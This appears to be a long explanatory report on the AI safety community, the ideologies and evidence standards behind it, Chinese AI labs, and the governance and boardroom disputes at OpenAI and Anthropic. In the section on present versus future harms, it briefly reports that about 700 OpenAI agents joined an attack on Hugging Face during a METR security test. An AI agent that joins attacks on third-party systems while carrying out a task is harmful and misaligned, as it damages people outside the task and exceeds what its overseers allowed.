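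Critics worry that people who read the same forums and move in the same circles will make the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* people make estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, the result is about 4.8, so agreement among 100 experts would provide about as much evidence as agreement among five independent experts.

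Nobody has measured that correlation, and the evidence on whether the community thinks alike is mixed. Almost all of the handful of safety researchers in Field's 2025 survey rejected the idea that people overstate catastrophic risks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found disagreement on many important questions and more opposition to the community's standard views than its author had expected. Members may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about how things would go wrong and what to do.

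Ahmed and colleagues show how ideas could travel from a forum to a lab or a ministry, but not what the lab or ministry would have done without those ideas. Many computer scientists outside the community have reached similar conclusions about the danger of AI, and officials may have listened to those scientists instead.

### Rules for evidence, and evidence from people

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the community escaped some of academia's faults by building its own institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths too. One possible loss is routine criticism from people who don't share its assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code that would supply more of this criticism. Its eight principles include independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty, and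 it has a three-level scale on which journals, funders and labs could score research.

Navaie argues that alignment research needs stricter standards because it has to show what a model will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A score of 99.9 per cent would be excellent on most benchmarks, but the remaining 0.1 per cent might include the disaster that the research was meant to rule out. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices:

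| Practice | Papers out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

If a quarter of all alignment papers cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain none about 6 per cent of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that the true share is lower, though Navaie did all the scoring alone. The result also partly reflects the measure, because a new paper can hardly cite a later replication of itself, although its authors could arrange an outside audit before publishing.

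Even if everyone adopted the code, it would address only part of Ahmed's critique. It would help outsiders catch weak claims, but a uniform community could follow every rule and still neglect the same questions.

People who use AI are a neglected source of evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about experiments, interviews and other research with human participants. Most agreed that such work is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to work less often with people from other disciplines. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric".

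Bo and colleagues warn that safety researchers may repeat an earlier mistake by devising technical remedies before they know how AI affects people. Researchers had built tools to explain AI systems' decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with those systems. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on AI too much.

Shared habits only partly explain why research with human participants is scarce. Interviewees named lack of time, money and access to volunteers as the main barriers, and many described tensions with mentors or institutions. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview probably liked this kind of research more than most, so resistance to it may be greater than the team found.

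### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more fundamental criticism. Their paper, presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the pursuit of AGI to seven related ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent eugenicist.

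Gebru and Torres argue that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the movement to build AGI. They say this movement harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps it escape accountability. Someone who believes in a nearly perfect future might accept a great deal of harm to reach it. According to TIME, Gebru also studies who bears that harm now, including the poorly paid workers, many in the Global South, on whom the industry depends.

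Gebru and Torres's strongest argument is about testing and doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose and maximum load are known, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be tested properly. Navaie, who writes from within alignment research, concedes much of the premise, accepting that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe.

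Defenders of the community can reply that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. A eugenicist's enthusiasm for transhumanism, for example, has no bearing on whether a powerful AI would resist shutdown. The seven labels also cover both people who want AGI as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, notes that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Gebru and Torres trace ideas through texts and public figures, which is weak evidence about what most researchers at a lab believe.

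This paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues both appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print.

### Present harms and future ones

Other scholars object more to the community's priorities than to its philosophy. They argue that present harms already have victims, and that researchers can check whether a remedy works. Money and officials' attention are limited, so a campaign about extinction may leave less of both for tackling fraud or discrimination. Companies may even welcome such a campaign, because nobody can yet hold them responsible for a future catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that Anthropic's safety policy has focused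 too much on catastrophes from the start, although criminals have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data.

The community's main answer to its critics is that some harms would be irreversible, so work on them has to start early. Recent events have made this argument more persuasive. In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face during a security test, a present harm of the kind people once called speculative. The incident does not show that the community has divided its effort well, and companies still publish little on misinformation or medicine.

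Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think the division is a mistake. They argue that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. Funders would then have to compare projects on their merits, but they would still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

Some hostile commentators call AI safety a paid influence campaign. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) accepts that many AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny, but argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests are promoting the accusation. Johnston runs a group that campaigns on AI, so this argument also deserves scrutiny.

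### Whether to work for a frontier lab

The community's most bitter dispute is about whether its members should work for AI companies. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and promised to put safety first, many in the community encouraged engineers to join them. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in the company.

Supporters argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful lab at the frontier can set an example. According to NPR, Dario Amodei calls this a "middle way" between not building the technology and building it recklessly. Opponents reply that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and that investors and suppliers of compute will eventually limit how careful any lab can be.

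Both sides could accept that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and still disagree. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if an ordinary lab builds the decisive system and 6 per cent if a careful one does. Without the careful lab, the risk is 10 per cent. If the careful lab enters and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the risk falls:

⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 6% ≈ 8.7%

But if the extra competition makes every lab a fifth more dangerous, the risk rises above where it started:

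⅔ × 12% + ⅓ × 7.2% = 10.4%

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The case for joining depends heavily on how much a careful lab speeds up the others.

The dispute became very public on 18 November 2026, the day before trading in Anthropic's shares began. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which CAIS organised, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), an account of the accompanying announcement, lists three charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting that prospect to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

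*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Torres, campaigners who want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The signatories are hard to dismiss as one faction, but they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have ties to other AI companies. Four of Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei, had signed an earlier CAIS statement on the risk of extinction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

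Nate Soares, another signatory and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the moral argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares is unsure whether it is ever right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that force the choice. By that standard, building safer models is not enough, and Anthropic should be doing everything it can to end the race.

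The charge about pausing is the easiest to check, because Anthropic did change its policy. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind and does little to reduce overall risk. The Center for AI Safety replied in its newsletter that weaker commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments further. Both arguments may be right, in which case only an agreement or law that binds all the labs would solve the problem.

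Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. At the listing the next day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and not to bend to business or political pressure. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that two months earlier, after a researcher resigned with similar complaints, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The spokesperson was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, but its critics question whether any lab is careful enough.

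Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic could be the best company available and still be inadequate. On this view, Anthropic looks good if competent, well-intentioned engineers can solve the remaining problems, and the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. A safety researcher deciding whether to apply there therefore has to judge how hard alignment is, which the community's experts disagree about.

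## Chinese labs: visits, staff records and the role of the state

American frontier labs recruit from the same universities, seek money from the same investors and argue with the same safety community, so it is hard to tell by studying them alone which of their practices are necessary for building frontier models. Chinese companies train similar models with younger staff and fewer chips, under a different kind of government. If Chinese labs do without a practice that American labs follow, it cannot be essential to the work, though it may still help.

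### A tour of the labs in spring 2026

In late April and early May 2026, a group of AI writers and researchers, mostly from the United States and Britain, toured labs in several Chinese cities. One of them, Nathan Lambert, who helps build open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Within 36 hours, he visited the start-ups Z.ai, Moonshot AI and 01.ai, Tsinghua University, the delivery company Meituan and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Two others on the trip, Kevin Xu and Matt White, wrote about it in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) and *Eight Days in China* respectively.

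Many of the people building the models were students. Xu met "interns", mostly doctoral students in their mid-twenties, who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data and chips as permanent staff. The labs said the field changes too fast for long experience to matter much. Professors let their students work at the labs because universities have too little compute to test the students' ideas, and the labs allow the students to publish jointly with their universities.

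American professors are short of compute too, but according to Lambert, OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and people worry that Google will keep its interns away from the important work. An American student who wants to use a frontier lab's chips may therefore have to leave university, as some at Berkeley reportedly do. Secrecy may explain the difference, since a lab that plans to publish its model has less to lose when an intern returns to university.

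Lambert also thinks that Chinese researchers let their egos interfere less. A large model combines many small improvements, and researchers often have to drop a good idea because it does not fit with the rest. Lambert found Chinese researchers more willing to accept this and to do dull work. The comparison relies partly on rumours that infighting brought down Meta's Llama group and that American labs have had to pay off a top researcher who kept complaining about a rejected idea. Chinese labs have rivalries too. White heard about two teams at one company that worked on the same problem and hid their results from each other until the next internal demonstration.

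Ordinary AI researchers in China earn modest salaries by American AI standards, according to White. If students and modestly paid staff can build models that Lambert puts three to nine months behind the American ones, the technology does not require nine-figure pay packages. But a lab that knows a method has worked elsewhere can skip many failed experiments, so star researchers may matter more to the lab that goes first. Some research leaders told Lambert that they wanted more original work, and others doubted that it would come soon without changes to education and incentives.

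The delivery company Meituan and the electronics company Xiaomi train their own models because they expect their products to depend on the technology and want to control it. Similar companies in the United States would usually buy access to somebody else's model. Chinese labs also build much of their own training material, such as simulated tasks for a model to practise on, because they consider the local suppliers poor. Most of the developers Lambert met used Anthropic's Claude to write software, although it is nominally banned in China. A company can tolerate its programmers using a banned product, but it could hardly rely on one to run a national delivery service.

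### Views on risk

Few of the Chinese researchers had much to say about AI's long-term risks. When Lambert asked how models ought to behave, they responded with "a simple confusion". Researchers at several labs cheerfully told Xu that AGI will have arrived when AI can replace them. They wanted AI to be safe but thought the government should make sure it is. White reports that most major labs employ safety researchers, who focus on moderating content, complying with regulations and preventing misuse.

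In *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, a guest speaking from Beijing also noted little alignment research there and no policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's on handling more dangerous models. The guest suggested that China lacks a long history of labs founded to build AGI. These observations are fairly good evidence that training large models does not by itself lead people to fear extinction. In the United States, forums, donors and fellowships also helped spread that fear.

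The researchers may have stayed silent for reasons other than indifference. Lambert at first attributed their reticence to humility, then corrected the essay to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Xu adds that ordinary researchers in China have little reason to spend time on policy because they have few ways to influence it. Researchers who did worry might also think it unwise to tell a foreign writer.

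### What a guest can see

The three accounts agree on many points, but the writers travelled together and heard many of the same conversations. Their hosts decided whom they met. Xu's group did not ask about smuggled chips because asking would have been rude. Lambert, replying to a reader, said about 30 per cent of the group spoke Mandarin.

Lambert described the Chinese labs as an ecosystem with "nothing but respect for peers". A reader who claimed to work at one of them replied on Interconnects that tribalism was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Lambert's comparison with American labs is also uneven, because he knows those partly through candid off-the-record conversations and the Chinese ones mostly through meetings with people on their best behaviour.

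Even what the visitors saw was open to interpretation. White found about six engineers at their desks in one lab on a holiday weekend, heard that staff worked from 10 or 11 a.m. to 7 p.m., and called the long hours a myth. Xu wrote that researchers worked overtime through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the corridor. A visitor can reliably see that the staff are young and want more Nvidia chips, since nobody has much reason to hide either. It takes longer to learn who gets promoted, who loses arguments and who decides which experiments get the chips.

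### DeepSeek's authors

Staff records cover more people than a tour can. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a trading fund, startled American investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to trace the people who wrote the company's first five papers. The Hoover Institution at Stanford published their update in June 2026.

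| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce frontier researchers without American help. The update says that most of the original findings have "sharpened", but the share of authors with American experience rose and the share who had worked only in China fell slightly. The 2026 figures leave out 85 authors with no known affiliation, so the true share who have worked only in China could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on where those 85 have worked.

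OpenAlex also confuses people who have the same name, and many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a "Xiaohong Chen" listed with 19,030 publications. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked the database against samples of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and concluded that it does not reliably distinguish people with the same name.

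The DeepSeek study shows signs of the same problem. Its list of American institutions where the authors had supposedly worked or studied includes Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston, a cancer centre in Houston and a fuel cell maker. The average author had 61 publications, a high number for a workforce that visitors describe as about 25 years old. The study also lists Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although the founder made his career in quantitative finance in China.

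Merging a DeepSeek engineer with a namesake in Boston gives the engineer an American past. Suppose that 130 of the 201 authors in the first study had really worked only in China, and that the database had merged 15 per cent of them with somebody abroad. The study would then have counted:

130 × 0.85 ≈ 111

The share who never left China, put at more than half, is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. One error would raise it: OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so a person who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there would appear never to have left. Mistaken merging is a bigger problem for the claim that authors with American experience are the most accomplished. A record that merges an author with a namesake includes the namesake's citations as well as the namesake's employer, so American experience and high citation counts would be correlated even if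 American training made no difference.

### Who stays in the United States

According to the update, 70 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston present this as a failure by the United States to keep the people it trains. But a sample drawn from the staff of a Chinese company will mostly contain people who went to China, and it leaves out those who took jobs at Google.

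Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. They were drawn from an earlier study's career data on 675 researchers with papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to Chinese institutions is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. The study classifies employers by the location of their headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's lab in Beijing could count as having stayed.

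The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Two others took leading positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

White got the impression that Chinese graduates of Stanford and Berkeley no longer join American labs by default. But White was meeting people in China, and so would have missed graduates who had stayed in California. More recent graduates may still behave differently from the 2019 group, and fewer Chinese researchers may be moving to the United States. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled researchers rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang take this as a sign that more Chinese researchers are staying at home, though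 they have no direct figure for 2022.

The two studies support different policies. If American universities mainly train China's workforce, restricting Chinese students could make sense. Simon (2026) argues that the United States has gained so much from attracting these students that it would lose by turning them away. The 87 who stayed support this argument, as do the many Chinese-born AI researchers in American industry.

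### What the state does

Two of the Chinese government's interventions are public. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese engineers founded and later moved to Singapore. New border rules took effect on 15 September 2026. China can now bar citizens from leaving if they break the rules on exporting or importing technology and the offence endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the new rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

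Journalists, relying mostly on anonymous sources, have described much wider controls. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that some have had to hand their passports to their employers, and that it is often unclear whether the company or the government wants this. By September the approval requirement also covered some executives' spouses and children, according to a later Bloomberg report cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). This was not a blanket ban, and the number of families affected was not publicly known.

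Unlike the published rule, which applies to people who have broken a regulation, the reported system covers people who have become important but done nothing wrong. If the reports are accurate, the system also gives Chinese researchers in the United States a new reason not to go home. White adds that the planning agency privately told Moonshot, ByteDance and another company to refuse American investment unless they had permission, which would give officials a say in who funds the labs.

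There is much less evidence about government money. Lambert heard many mentions of government help but could not tell how much it was worth. Districts of Beijing compete to host technology companies and probably help them with permits. The state's largest contribution may be education. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of DeepSeek's authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, or to its institutes, and others came from public universities such as Peking and Tsinghua. The database's errors affect these numbers too.

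The government also wants the industry to depend less on foreign technology, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Everyone Lambert asked would buy more Nvidia chips if they could, though they spoke well of Huawei's for running finished models. Lambert mentions no order to switch, so it is hard to separate the effect of official pressure from that of the Nvidia shortage, much of which comes from American export controls. Lambert also saw no hint that China's top leaders influence technical decisions about models. If that is right, the American government affects the labs' daily work at least as visibly as the Chinese government does.

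### Why so many Chinese models are open

Most of the leading Chinese labs publish the weights of at least some models. Companies like Meituan lose little revenue by doing this, because they earn their money from other services, such as deliveries, and do not need to charge for the model. They also benefit from outside developers finding faults in the general model, while keeping private the version they have adapted for their own products.

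Start-ups need credibility, and White reports that open models help labs to gain it with researchers abroad and to recruit. One lab leader told Xu that publishing keeps staff honest, because outsiders can check whether a model is as good as its makers say. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen because they perform well and cost little.

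Premier Li Qiang praised open source in a speech in March 2026. But ByteDance, the competitor that other labs fear most, keeps its leading models closed, so openness is very unlikely to be compulsory. The government's praise may matter less than the fact that it lets companies publish some of their best models for anyone in the world to download, even though it blocked the sale of Manus and reportedly restricts researchers' travel.

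Commercial pressure seems to best explain which labs keep their models open. Xu found the labs divided, though White thinks openness is simply the default. Some labs that need revenue preferred to sell access to models of a trillion parameters or more, and saw no point in giving them away when almost nobody can run them themselves. Labs inside rich companies were happier to publish models of that size. Moonshot and DeepSeek are exceptions. Neither has a rich parent company, but both published models of more than a trillion parameters in April 2026. ByteDance, which has a popular product to protect, behaves much like OpenAI.

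### Shared habits and copied ones

Working life at Chinese and American labs is similar in several ways. Chinese researchers told Lambert that they change employers often, and that many students who had planned academic careers now want to stay in industry. Both countries' labs are short of compute. Some Chinese labs told Xu that they split their chips 3:1:1 between research, the first stage of training and later stages. The Chinese hosts were astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, though researchers at American labs also complain of shortages.

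These similarities are weaker evidence than the differences, because Chinese labs did not develop in isolation. Two societies may share a custom because it suits their circumstances or because one learned it from the other, a difficulty anthropologists call Galton's problem. The researchers White met read X every day, although China blocks it, and download American work from Hugging Face. Chinese labs also learn from one another. Kyle Chan notes in written testimony to a US House committee that Z.ai adopted a DeepSeek method for reducing the cost of processing long texts.

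Of the traits that Chinese and American labs share, the demand for chips most plausibly comes from the technology, since training a model takes the same computation in both countries. The pursuit of AGI is easier to explain by imitation. Xiaomi and Meituan already had good businesses when they took up language models, after American labs had shown that the technology worked.

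## Founders and boards: what court records, filings and biographies show about personal power

Unlike Xiaomi and Meituan, the earliest AGI labs had to raise money for an idea that most investors thought absurd. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and leader, describes how close the company came to failing. As Jasmine Sun retold the story to 80,000 Hours, the founders had no product and no business plan, and venture capitalists turned them down. They were running out of money when Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund risked several million dollars, simply because he believed that AGI was possible. Peter Thiel, also of Founders Fund, was among those who thought it crazy even to consider.

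Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a year later a group that feared any one company controlling AI founded OpenAI. Nosek's decision may therefore have shaped more than one lab. But biographers write about bets that paid off. Neural networks would have succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet contest without DeepMind, and somebody else might have founded an AGI lab a few years later.

No published study appears to have measured the personalities of the people who run frontier labs, so it is hard to explain such histories by the leaders' characters. Management researchers have tried to infer chief executives' narcissism from signs such as the size of their photographs in annual reports, but this method is too crude for judging one person. Colleagues' descriptions can't replace such a study, especially when they come from a lawsuit. Leaders' decisions are easier to study than their characters, and court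 records now describe several of these decisions in detail.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The non-profit's board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, Altman, and its duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Altman held no direct stake in the company.

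The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had funded; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could remove a director or the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the technology chief, temporarily replaced Altman. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. At a trial in 2026, Toner attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy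 businessperson’*, Associated Press, 2026).

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever later recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That position is coherent for a charity set up to make AI safe, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and shares were at risk.

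By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed too, and testified in 2026 that the aim was to keep the company from being destroyed.

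Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board.

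The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for a different chief executive. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable, because Microsoft could supply both salaries and chips. The staff's letter is not clear evidence of loyalty to Altman, because many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Signing also became safer as more colleagues signed. Altman's informal power came from being the person whom staff and investors could agree to bring back.

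### What Sutskever said under oath

Sutskever gave sworn pretrial testimony in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, parts of which a user posted on the forum LessWrong, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Removing him became feasible only after several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority on the board.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence and received a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

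Those answers came mostly from questions by a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked where the evidence had come from. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. The memo also repeated a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had reported this from a conversation with another executive, but Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He also didn't check a claim about Brockman with Brockman. Sutskever said that doing so "didn't occur to me", and that the affair had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

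The accusations may still be true. Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But a long memo full of examples from one colleague is closer to one witness's evidence than to that of many. Sutskever thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

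Sutskever also described a proposal, on the weekend after the dismissal, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not name. If his account is right, about ten people discussed by phone whether to combine two leading labs, without consulting the staff or investors of either.

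Republic World's *OpenAI showdown* reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and his deposition shows that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reason to protect the company, so his damaging statements about its chief executive deserve more weight. His explanation that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced deserves less weight, since he was one of the directors who voted.

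### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. By 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026), the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it and the others refused. He left the board in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them.

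Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to the non-profit. OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts had come with no conditions and that he had supported a for-profit arm. It called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May 2026. Musk could not sue over harm that had happened before certain cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the other two. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), Musk announced an appeal and said that the only open question was when the defendants had stolen the charity,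 although the jury had not decided whether they had.

The court therefore did not decide who was telling the truth about OpenAI's early years. Each side's lawyers chose documents and witnesses to make the other side's leader look untrustworthy, and both sides often succeeded. Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives. Altman testified that when Musk was asked who would control OpenAI after his death, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. Sutskever, who had admired Musk, said that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive".

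The points that both sides accepted are safer to rely on. They agreed that the founders had discussed a for-profit arm early on, though Musk testified that Altman had promised that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Musk's own AI company was for-profit from the start. The founders agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, and their most bitter argument seems to have been over who would be in charge. If someone else had won that argument in 2018, OpenAI's products and safety policies might have been different, but it would probably still have looked for investors.

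### Who formally controls the labs

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The old non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owns 26 per cent of it, according to ForkLog's *Microsoft Retains 27% Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure*. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued that stake at about $130 billion and said the non-profit "remains in control". Microsoft received 27 per cent of the company and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

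Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its power. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. One reason for doubt is that the same people can sit on both boards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. One of the two must chair the safety committee.

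According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, profit used to come second to the mission in everything OpenAI did, but now does so only in decisions about safety and security. The group also says that the Foundation shares the power to dismiss directors with others, whereas *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists sole authority to appoint and remove them among the demands of the state attorneys general. If the campaigners are right, the officials got less than they asked for. Altman's dismissal is a reason not to read too much into either version, since the old board had broader powers and they still failed.

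Anthropic has divided control between its founders and a trust. In its filing, Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees", who elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

A single vacancy can deprive a group of its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's board had seven seats in early October 2026. The trust was entitled to elect four directors, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one class of investors elected the seventh. But one of the trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the right to break ties, so he would have won a vote that divided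 the two groups.

The power of Anthropic's seven founders comes from a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and is held by a company they all own. A draft of the filing called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares if most of the founders cannot agree. It expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

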